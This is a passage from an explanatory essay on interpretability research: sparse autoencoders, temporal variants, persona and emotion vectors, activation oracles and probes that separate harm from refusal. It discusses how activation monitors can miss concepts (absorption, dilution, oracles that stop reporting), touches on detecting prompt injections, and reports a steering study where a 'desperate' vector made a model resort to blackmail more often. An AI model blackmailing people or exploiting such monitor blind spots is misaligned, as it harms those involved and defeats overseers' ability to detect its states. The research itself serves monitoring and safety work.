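In a related effect, called splitting, a broad item breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. One of the first cases involved base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A small SAE had a single item for base64 text, while a larger one had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes an item for punctuation that splits into items for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

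Absorption is harder to notice. The general item remains, but it is inactive wherever a more specific item is active. In Martin-Linares and Ling's example, an item for numerical quantities stops activating on dates once dates have their own item.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the blue square. Let (1, 0) be the direction for quantities in general, and suppose that being a date adds (0, 1), so the activation for a date is (1, 1). Rebuilding it from the two directions takes a total strength of 2, while a single SAE latent along (0.71, 0.71) takes 1.41. Since every date is a quantity, (0, 1) never occurs alone and the SAE doesn't need an item for it. Training therefore favours a dictionary with one item for dates and another for all other quantities. The reconstruction is perfect, so you can't tell from the error that the "quantity" item leaves out dates.

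This gap could matter a great deal for harm. For example, a network might represent harm equally well in 1,000 harmful passages, 200 of them about weapons. If an item for dangerous weapons absorbed those 200, the item named "harm" would respond to at most the other 800, and a monitor that relied on it would miss every passage about weapons. The example is invented and doesn't show how often absorption affects harm in real SAEs.

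Splitting and absorption both seem to come largely from the training. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites a mathematical analysis that derives both from the penalty on total strength. A different training objective can also reduce them. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once, and the smallest must rebuild the activations by itself, so it has to keep broad items. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, this substantially reduced splitting and absorption on a standard benchmark.

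SAE latents also switch off for reasons that nobody has fully explained. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded which latents were active on a noun such as "shovel" and then added compatible adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the original latents should have stayed active, but typically between 20% and 60% of them switched off. The researchers doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs showed much the same pattern.

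Many of the silenced SAE latents had been active on the same noun in earlier layers. For about 80% of this group, the score from which the encoder computes a latent's strength was close to zero on the noun, and few scores were strongly negative. A small change in the activation had apparently switched these latents off. Counting active latents can therefore make a slight change in the network look like a large one.

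### No canonical units

Leask and colleagues tested more directly whether SAEs find a definitive set of concepts. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using eight SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items.

To test for completeness, they moved single latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which meant they added information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others made it worse because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE was therefore incomplete and not just coarser.

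They then tested whether the items in a large dictionary could be broken down. They trained a second SAE to rebuild each direction in the 49,152-item dictionary from a set of 2,304 more basic ones, using about four per direction on average. The second SAE split the direction for Albert Einstein into basic directions that included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the basic directions picked the right original from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

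The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so an item such as "Einstein" may contain information that its pieces don't. The experiments also covered only two language models and no very large SAEs. But they show that enlarging the dictionary added both new information and new combinations of old information, so no size gave a complete list. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

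### One fence, four fences or 98,304 items

This looks a lot like Rothstein's fences. A square field has one fence or four depending on the standard for counting, and a network seems to have 768 concepts or 98,304 depending on the size of the dictionary. In both cases, several answers fit the facts and somebody has to choose one. Absorption also resembles the rule against counting a whole fence along with its four sides, because a date activates the item for dates but not the one for quantities.

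The resemblance, though, concerns the SAE's items (the carriers, in the terms of the thermometer example) and not the concepts they stand for (the contents). Einstein was one man and commas are easy to count, yet the items for both split or decompose. Having to choose a dictionary size therefore can't show that a concept lacks stable units.

The pieces of a fence also differ in kind from the pieces an SAE produces. One side of a fence is part of the fence, but neither being German nor the letter E is part of Einstein. The second SAE broke a direction into other directions, which reflects how the SAE arranges its dictionary and is unrelated to the part relation in mereology. People also choose a standard for counting fences to suit a purpose, such as enclosing a field or ordering paint, whereas how finely an SAE's dictionary divides things depends on its size and its penalty, which have nothing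 to do with the purpose of a concept.

Even so, concepts without stable units could split more readily. An SAE might keep one item for commas because they are all alike, while the many forms of harm have less in common. Leask and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of concept, so this is only a guess.

### Days of the week on a circle

Concepts that vary continuously pose a different problem. In Llama's activations, for example, weekdays form a loop and temperatures form a curve. Such shapes are good evidence against the strong feature hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues call them concept manifolds and distinguish three ways an SAE could represent one.

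In *capture*, a small fixed group of SAE latents represents the whole shape. A circle lies in a plane, so two latents are enough to specify any point on it, just as latitude and longitude locate any town on a map. If the circle represents the days of the week, both latents are active for every day, and neither corresponds to a single day such as Wednesday.

In *tiling*, each SAE latent covers one stretch of the shape. A shape representing the week might have seven latents, one for each day, with neighbouring latents overlapping in the hours around midnight.

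*Dilution* is a mixture of the two. Many SAE latents respond to overlapping stretches of the shape, some broad and some narrow, and no small group accounts for all of it.

The penalty pushes an SAE toward tiling. One latent that points straight at Wednesday needs less total strength than two that locate it by coordinates, just as the blue square had a lower penalty with a single item. But tiling takes more dictionary items, so whether an SAE tiles also depends on how many are available.

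Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space, and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. Compact capture worked best with about four active latents. Unrelated shapes had to share latents when fewer were active, and the SAEs shifted towards dilution when more were.

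The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts varied one thing at a time, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". For each concept, they added the most useful SAE latents to a group one by one and measured how much of the concept's shape the group could reconstruct. The reconstruction kept improving well after the group had as many latents as the shape has dimensions. So the SAEs had not captured the shapes compactly, and on average they were in the dilution regime.

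Individual SAE latents behaved like local detectors, with different ones responding most strongly to different days of the week. Among those that responded to years, some peaked at years with the same last digit, and others responded to a particular decade. Together they covered the whole range, but no single latent was enough to identify the year.

Most of these concepts have a scale that people already use, such as degrees or years. The researchers also included the formality of a text, using 1,000 labelled examples, and political bias. Formality is the closest to atmosphere because it is a property of a whole passage and has no natural unit. The main result is an average over concepts, so it doesn't show whether formality did better or worse than temperature.

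Dilution could mislead anyone who monitored a single SAE latent. Suppose a network represented menace along a curve, from mild to extreme, and an SAE covered the curve with several latents, each responding to one part of it. As a conversation became more menacing, a latent found on mildly menacing texts would activate more strongly at first, then stop as neighbouring latents became active instead. On a graph of that one latent, the most dangerous part of the conversation could look like the safest. Nobody has shown that menace lies on such a curve, but it varies by degree, as temperature does. Steering with one SAE latent has a similar weakness because, according to Bhalla and colleagues, it can push an activation off the curve instead of along it.

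### Putting the pieces back together

A defender of SAEs can reply that splitting a concept's shape into fragments doesn't necessarily lose it. If an SAE rebuilds the activations accurately, the strengths of its features, taken together, must preserve the shape in some form. Bhalla and colleagues make this point and conclude that the question is whether the SAE organizes the shape in a useful way. The argument is sound, but it applies only to the part of the activations that the SAE rebuilds. Their SAEs explained roughly 85% of the variance in the activations, and a subtle concept could lie mostly in the other 15%.

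Researchers can also try to reassemble the fragments. SAE latents that capture a shape together tend to be active at the same time, while those that each cover a different part of it tend not to be. For example, a latent for Monday is rarely active at the same time as one for Thursday. Either pattern is a sign that two latents belong to the same concept. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model from the physics of magnets that separates these direct links from coincidences, such as two latents both being active on nearly every input.

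Without using labels, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Uncertainty comes in degrees and has no natural unit, so this is a modest success with a diffuse concept. Grouping SAE latents by the similarity of their directions worked much worse in a small comparison on three concepts. That fits Costa and Tolooshams' argument that overlap between two directions means little unless we know how often and how strongly an SAE uses them together.

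The reassembly is unreliable because some SAE latents respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the pattern of links. Bhalla and colleagues describe the procedure as a workaround until someone designs a tool to find shapes from the start. A person also has to recognize what a recovered group represents. That is easy for temperature, where the activations line up from freezing to hot, but would be harder for a concept whose range nobody has measured.

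### Would random directions do as well?

Everything so far assumes that an SAE's items reflect the network's own concepts at least roughly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, starting with simulated activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them. They then tested whether four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 items, could recover the original directions.

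When every direction was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none, and one found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, TopK SAEs recovered 43% and the other three kinds 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

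These activations fitted the SAE's assumptions perfectly, because they were sums of a few separate items from a definite list. Most of the SAEs still failed to find the list. So if an SAE misses harm in a real network, harm's lack of a clear boundary is only one possible reason.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at random values. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned a network's concepts, these SAEs should do much worse than fully trained ones. The most successful kind, which kept every direction close to its random starting point, scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted its activity, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 when one item had to identify a concept such as a text's language or sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts,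 such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

"Close" is a loose description, because training could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. SAEs whose directions couldn't move at all were clearly worse at rebuilding activations (0.58 against 0.85 of the variance) and at editing (about 0.6 against 0.73). But they were just as good at identifying concepts using a single dictionary item in at least one setting. The dictionaries had more than 70,000 items, so some will match a given concept by luck.

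Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. The criticism matters for diffuse concepts because the evidence that an SAE has found one is often just an item that has a plausible description and picks out the right texts. An item called "ominous mood" would need to outperform the best item from a partly random SAE before we could put much trust in its name.

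Another way to check whether an SAE's items are the network's own is to train a second SAE on the same network, which should find the same items. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their individual directions matched poorly. On activations from a single concept, such as the days of the week, the SAEs gave much more similar results for where each activation lay on the shape those activations form. For continuous concepts, the shape may therefore be a better candidate for the network's own unit than any item in the dictionary.

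Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make SAE items more stable. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 items, kept those that mattered most to the network's predictions, and used them to start the next round of training. After seven rounds, 197 items had survived the last two selections. This number doesn't estimate how many items are naturally stable, because the researchers copied the part of the encoder that detects each selected item into the next round and froze it. But the result suggests that a small core of items can remain useful while the others change.

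### Which missing boundaries cause trouble?

An SAE should have little difficulty with stuff-like concepts. A mood that lasts for 500 tokens is penalized 500 times, but its latent also helps to reconstruct 500 activations. Widespread concepts may even be easier to recover, since the simulated SAEs mostly recovered common directions. This suggests that an SAE is more likely to lack a latent for an obscure bridge than for gloom.

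When a concept lacks stable units, the number of items an SAE has for it is meaningless. Whether an SAE has one item for harm or forty depends largely on the size of its dictionary, and the forty need not match any division a court or a doctor would recognize. The SAE can still detect harm if somebody can work out which items belong together, but this takes the same kind of judgement as labelling examples for a probe.

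Vague concepts are harder for SAEs to represent when they lie on a curve rather than along a single direction. Dilution then spreads the concept's degrees over many dictionary items, so no single item's strength measures how far along the curve a text is. SAEs handle this kind of diffuse concept badly because each item is a straight direction and the concept's shape is curved.

People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, and Bolik and colleagues tested whether SAEs reflect such judgments. They ranked the members of each category by how many active SAE latents each word shared with the category's name, and found essentially no correlation with human rankings. This is limited evidence about how SAEs treat degrees of membership. The measure counted which latents were active but ignored how strongly, and an SAE would be expected to record degree in those strengths. Comparing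 the network's activations directly, without an SAE, also reproduced human rankings poorly. Typicality also differs from degree of membership, since a penguin is an untypical bird but still clearly a bird.

Non-locality remains a problem because the SAE's training objective evaluates each activation separately. An SAE can find the drift of a conversation only if the network has already combined that information into the activation at some token.

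## Do tools that read one token at a time miss context and atmosphere?

A standard SAE reads one activation at a time, but the model's layers pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last full stop of a ghost story could contain the mood of the whole story. Whether an SAE detects that mood depends on how much of it the model carries forward and on whether the SAE's training favours concepts that persist across tokens.

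### What the penalty assumes about time

The SAE objective adds up a separate penalty for every token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, showed that this amounts to an assumption about how texts unfold. Minimizing the objective is equivalent to finding the most probable strengths for the SAE latents, given the activations and a prior, which is an assumption about how probable different strengths are in advance. If the strengths at two tokens incur penalties R₁ and R₂, their prior probability is proportional to:

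e^(−λ(R₁ + R₂)) = e^(−λR₁) × e^(−λR₂)

The probability is a product of one factor per token, which means the tokens are independent. The factors have the same form at every position, so the prior allows for as many active SAE latents at the first token as at the five-hundredth.

Suppose an SAE latent for gloom has strength 2 on ten tokens of a long text. Its total strength is 20 whether those tokens form one gloomy sentence or are scattered over ten pages, so the penalty is the same, even though any reader would expect gloom to come in stretches. An SAE can still learn a latent that stays active for a whole chapter, but the penalty doesn't favor it over one that switches on and off.

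Lubana and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to see whether real activations fit the assumption. At each position, they estimated how many directions the activations from many texts spread over. Their measure gives 4 if the variation is split evenly between four directions, but about 1.06 if 97% of it lies along one direction and 1% along each of the other three. The result rose steadily as the texts went on, but stayed almost constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

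They use the measure to approximate how many concepts an activation needs. But it describes variety across texts, which can grow without any single activation becoming more complex. If each text had exactly one of fifty equally common topics, and the topics had perpendicular directions, every activation would contain one concept but the measure would be 50. The finding is good evidence that positions in a text are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that later tokens need more SAE latents.

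The researchers also approximated each activation as closely as they could with a weighted sum of the activations before it. With a context of 500 tokens, this sum accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Unrelated vectors would account for some of it too. Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries, so 500 random directions would account for about 22% of the variance of a random activation. Text from an unrelated document would probably do better, because all English prose has a lot in common. Even so, activations at different tokens are clearly far from independent.

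### Separating the old from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, temporal feature analysis, which splits each activation into two parts. An attention mechanism, like those language models use to draw on earlier tokens, predicts as much of the activation as it can from the past. An SAE then encodes the remainder. The method assumes independence only for this remainder. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as the best standard SAE in the comparison.

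To test the method on events, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 short stories in which the action changes suddenly. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when the tokens came from the same event than from different events. With standard SAEs, similarity was low in both cases. In another set of stories, the SAE representations grouped tokens by word, putting one "and" with another regardless of what was happening in the story.

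The researchers also divided the activations into a slow-changing part and a fast-changing part. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow part and 0.18 with the fast part. So standard SAEs capture the fast part better, but they still capture some of the slow part.

Some of the smoothness comes from the design, because the predictable part is built from a weighted average of the past, which tends to change slowly whatever the text is about. This helps explain why it traced a much straighter path through a conversation than the SAE representations did. The result for events is more informative, because a plain average would blur the boundary between two events. In 1,000 conversations, the predictable part also separated the user's words from the assistant's, although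 nobody had labelled the speakers and the tool had learned from a version of the model without chat training.

Garden-path sentences test context on a smaller scale. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "man" as a noun and have to start again when they reach "the boat". Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between subject, verb and object were almost the same in both versions when computed from the predictable part, but differed sharply when computed from the SAE representations. Grouping words by their predictable parts also gave the correct reading, with "man" as the verb, while grouping them by their SAE representations suggested the misleading one. The stable similarities alone are weaker evidence, because a representation that blurred neighbouring words together could produce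 them too.

One experiment changed activations instead of only describing them. The researchers linked nine words in a network and generated a long text by moving repeatedly from a word to a randomly chosen neighbour. Gemma learned from the text alone which words could follow which. These links are context in a strict sense, because they exist only in that text. For four of the nine words, replacing the predictable part of the activation at the last token with that of another word changed the model's predictions in the way the links required. The same edit failed with every other representation.

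The method has drawbacks. Its predictable part is a dense block of numbers, not a short list of active items, so nobody can tell which portion represents topic, speaker or mood. Training also became unstable on some Llama runs until the researchers changed the SAE component. Near the end of the network, the predictable part dominated the SAE.

### SAE latents that last

Another method keeps the dictionary but trains some of its items to have similar strengths from one token to the next. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves 20% of an SAE's dictionary for high-level concepts and leaves the rest for details such as grammar. The high-level items are trained to rebuild each activation as well as they can by themselves. An extra training term makes their strengths at one token resemble those at the previous token more than those at tokens from other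 texts. The comparison with other texts prevents the SAE from satisfying this term by giving every text the same constant strengths.

The researchers trained these temporal SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model, and tested them on exam questions. Probes on the temporal SAEs were better than probes on standard SAEs at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. On Gemma, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for two standard designs. Steering also worked better over a sample of 30 concepts. At high strengths, steering with a standard SAE often made the model repeat a single token, while steering with the temporal SAE changed the subject and kept the text readable.

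What the SAE recovers depends on the distance between the tokens compared during training. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random recent one instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11 on Pythia, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. Researchers have to choose this distance, and one that works for the subject of an exam question may not work for the tone of a joke.

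The tests are also better evidence about topics than about moods. An exam question stays on one subject, but a single line can change the tone of a scene, and training that rewards similarity between neighbouring tokens works against capturing that change. The "context" in these tests was only the identity of the question, which an SAE could recognize from a repeated name without representing how a remark fits its surroundings.

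In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained temporal SAEs on the same two models. They found that the high-level items changed more smoothly than the others on Gemma, as intended, but less smoothly on Pythia.

### SAE latents with a memory

Luo and colleagues first checked whether persistence already exists in standard SAEs, because they didn't want to decide in advance which concepts last. After an SAE latent has been active, later activations lie further along its direction than usual. This effect fades more slowly in real documents than in ones assembled from unrelated sentences, and the rate varies widely between latents.

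Their Persistent SAE gives every SAE latent a state, h, that carries over from token to token:

hₜ = p × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − p) × aₜ

Here aₜ is the SAE latent's response to the current token, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns separately for each latent. Suppose the response is 10 at one token and 0 afterwards. With p = 0.1, the state jumps to 9, then drops to 0.9 and 0.09. With p = 0.99, it reaches only 0.1 but takes 69 tokens to fall by half. If the response instead stays at 10 for 69 tokens, the state with p = 0.99 climbs to 5. The state of a latent with p near 1 therefore changes little after one gloomy word but can build up over a gloomy page.

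Training raises an SAE latent's p when retaining that latent helps to reconstruct later activations. Most latents were fast, and a small minority were slow. The slowest responded more often than average at punctuation and conjunctions, where earlier research suggests that models gather information about a sentence, while the fast ones responded more often at nouns. The researchers also joined exam questions from different subjects. A probe using the slowest latents identified the current subject nearly as well as a probe using latents chosen with subject labels.

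Reconstruction on Gemma was as good as a standard SAE's, with 73% of the variance explained. The main drawback was that the slowest SAE latents, which would most interest anyone looking for atmosphere, were the hardest to interpret. A language model's descriptions of when a latent would be active scored 0.89 for the fast half of the dictionary and 0.79 for the slowest 1%. This gap may partly reflect the scoring method, which tests individual responses even though a slow latent's information builds up over many tokens.

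Luo and colleagues also tried the method on hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They trained a probe at the end of the suspicious passage and tested it up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks, so the probe couldn't rely on the agent's later misbehaviour. Standard SAEs and fast SAE latents gave the clearest signal at the passage itself, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens. The slow states retained more of the signal.

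The slow state is part of the SAE, so it can preserve a signal that the network itself has dropped. That is useful for a monitor, but it doesn't locate the concept in the network. Luo and colleagues suspect that both the SAE's memory and the network's own memory contribute. Their steering test supports a role for the network. They asked Gemma whether the text contained an injection while pushing its activation along directions taken from SAE latents. Its answer shifted more with directions from the slow latents than with directions from standard SAEs. However, Gemma was only reading another model's transcripts, so the test doesn't show what influenced the agent that produced them.

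### Averages and personas

Averaging activations can reveal a property that lasts across many tokens, with less compute. Suppose a mood adds 1 to an activation's projection at every token, while differences between words add noise with a typical size of 5. The noise hides the mood at any one token. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces the noise to 0.5 if it is independent between tokens, while the mood's contribution stays at 1. The real gain is smaller because the noise at neighbouring tokens is related.

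The SAE mentioned earlier that works on the average activation of a whole turn uses this. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare its output with that of a standard SAE, both trained on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. Claude preferred the averaged version as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when Claude had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged version and 95% with the standard one, which often preserves particular phrases. Averaging also weakens information about order, so a turn that starts warmly and ends with a threat could have much the same average as one that is mildly unpleasant throughout.

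Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues developed at Anthropic in 2025, apply averaging to character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the procedure starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and automatically produces two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, like Husieva and Alvarez's direction for harm.

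Developers can use the vector to monitor a model or steer it, for example to weaken an unwanted trait that further training introduced. Researchers later made ten such vectors, two for each dimension of the Big Five model of personality, and combined them to control several traits at once.

A persona doesn't belong to any particular word or sentence and has no clear start or end in a text, so the method is a fairly direct answer to the worry that diffuse concepts can't have directions. But like a probe, it picks up any difference between its two groups of examples, such as the length of the answers. We also can't tell from a vector made from averages whether a trait is present at every token or only at the few where it affects the wording.

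### Emotions without a standing mood

Research on emotions has come closer to answering that last question. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They averaged the activations within each story from the fiftieth token onwards, then averaged across each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean for all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of other subject matter.

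The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. When the dose was changed from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, though only one digit had changed and the user still sounded cheerful. The danger comes from the combination of drug and dose, not from any single word. Because the fear isn't the speaker's, this case is more like the atmosphere of a scene than the feelings of a character in it.

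Steering with the vectors changes Claude's behaviour. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into about a 77% preference. The "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points. In a fictional scenario, the "desperate" vector made an early version of the model resort to blackmail more often, and the "calm" vector made it do so less often.

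So emotion concepts are located in the strongest of the three senses, but the vectors track the emotion that matters for the current or upcoming phrase rather than a lasting mood. When the user's feelings called for a different emotion in the reply, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was only weakly correlated with their activity at the start of the reply (0.11). Some context does carry over. When a user said that their marriage had been going badly rather than well, activity in the later layers still differed slightly during an identical sentence about an anniversary party, and the difference grew again just before Claude's reply.

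Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a direction that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, even where it wasn't relevant. They trained a probe on dialogues in which speakers expressed their emotion, hid it or talked about something neutral. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. It was right 71% of the time for expressed emotions, 76% for hidden ones and 39% when the topic was neutral. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little to do with emotion, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

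The researchers conclude that if the model has a lasting emotional state for each character, that state is either not a simple direction or not held in every activation. The model could leave the information at earlier tokens and use attention to fetch it when it becomes relevant. The experiments show signs of this. When a text mentioned a calm friend and later referred to the friend as "her", the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers.

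A reader can stop thinking about the murder on page one while reading about the weather on page ten, then recall it when somebody knocks at the door. If a model treats mood the same way, a tool that examines a neutral token may correctly find no gloom in that token's activation, even though the model would continue the story gloomily. Making the tool's output smoother wouldn't help. The tool would have to examine several tokens, including those where the mood matters.

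This is compatible with the results for temporal SAEs, which come from different models. The subject of an exam question may also stay active throughout, while an emotion comes and goes. The emotion experiments don't rule out a lasting representation of atmosphere either, because they tested for the emotions of speakers, and a scene can be ominous while everyone in it is happy.

### Asking for a description

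*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The oracles' training includes answering questions about activations in conversation, sorting activations into categories, and predicting the tokens that come before or after a stretch of activations. A researcher can ask about a mood without training a new probe for it. An answer such as "the messages are polite but increasingly threatening" can express a diffuse state that would be awkward to assemble from a list of SAE latents.

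It is hard to know where an oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from the reconstruction. If somebody asks whether a story is ominous, the oracle could recover details such as the creaking stairs and the locked cellar, then infer the mood from them. Its answer would be correct even if the original model had never represented the story as ominous.

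Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about things that aren't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that had learned extra information through fine-tuning, so that reading the prompt wasn't enough. That check doesn't work for atmosphere, because anyone who recovers enough of the text can work out its mood. Researchers could instead change the activation slightly along a candidate direction for mood and see whether the oracle's description and the original model's continuation change together.

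Oracles can also fail to mention things that are present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles that fail to report particular concepts because of further training. A monitor built on such an oracle could describe most of a conversation fluently but omit the concept it was meant to detect.

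Natural language autoencoders, the description tools used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, are trained by reconstructing activations, without question-and-answer pairs. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Both copies get a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. The tool still reads one activation at a time, but it can describe each one in several paragraphs.

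Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool's descriptions usually get the theme right even when they invent details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king who isn't mentioned but be right about the dynasty. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Both findings are encouraging for detecting atmosphere, which is more like a theme than a detail and tends to last across many tokens. But themes are also easier to guess. Once the tool has identified a ghost story, it can add "ominous" and probably be right, whether or not the activation contains that information.

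One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes to match. At the end of the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. The couplet then ended as intended about half the time. Nobody has yet reported the same test for mood, such as changing "gloomy" to "cheerful" without changing any of the events described.

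The reward favours any text the second copy can use, even if it is false or unreadable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of texts so that the descriptions start out sensible, and they found that descriptions of Claude models became more informative during the main training. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports less reassuring results. When descriptions started out implausible, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs, training raised the share of plausible ones only from 0.08% to 0.7%. When they started out more plausible, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. The post leaves open whether this would happen at larger scales.

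Anthropic is nevertheless pursuing this approach. In the December 2026 statement of priorities, Lindsey calls translating activations into text tractable and says that monitors the company runs in production are already based on such tools, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

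## Has harm been found inside language models?

A probe that flags "How do I make a bomb?" may be detecting harm, or only something that goes with harm, such as the word "bomb" or signs that the model is about to refuse. It could also be reproducing a policy of the people who labelled its training examples, which other people might not share. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 can distinguish between some of these possibilities.

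Most of them report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Harm or the model's own refusal?

Chat models refuse many harmful requests, so a direction in their activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones might only predict refusal. To address this, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. They compared the activations in these cases with those for requests the models handled correctly.

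The answer depended on the token examined. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message. At the last token of the message itself, the model represented harmful requests similarly, whether or not it accepted them. At the last formatting token, the requests it accepted had similar representations, even if they were harmful.

This pattern doesn't prove that the model recognized the harm in requests it accepted, so Zhao and colleagues also tried steering. They followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

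The change to "Certainly" is the more informative result, because steering towards refusal should favour "No". A general shift towards agreeing can't explain it either, since steering along the same direction without the added question made the models refuse harmless requests. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because the model may still have judged the request harmless, or the steering may have favoured "No" regardless. Even so, the experiment locates harm in the strongest of the three senses, at least for harm that a model can recognize in a single request.

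The models' internal representations of harm sometimes detected it more accurately than a separate safety classifier did. On harmful requests phrased persuasively, a detector that used Qwen2's harmfulness representation was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to recognize unsafe text.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that a direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts detected harm with an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 models. Harm was just as easy to detect in versions of four small models that other people had modified to stop refusing. A causal analysis in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) also places recognition and refusal in different parts of the network. Early layers use context to detect whether a prompt is harmful,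 and a small set of neurons in the final layer determines whether the model answers or refuses.

The separation between the two directions varies by layer and model. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* (2026) found them tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle) between them in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The same paper compared the harm direction with directions for basic moral concerns. About 85% of the harm direction lay outside them in GPT-OSS, though the overlap was larger in OLMo-3. So a model doesn't represent a harmful request simply as something immoral.

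### One direction or many?

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. In every layer but one, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probes' directions. This suggests that the model has one general direction for harm, with small variations for each kind.

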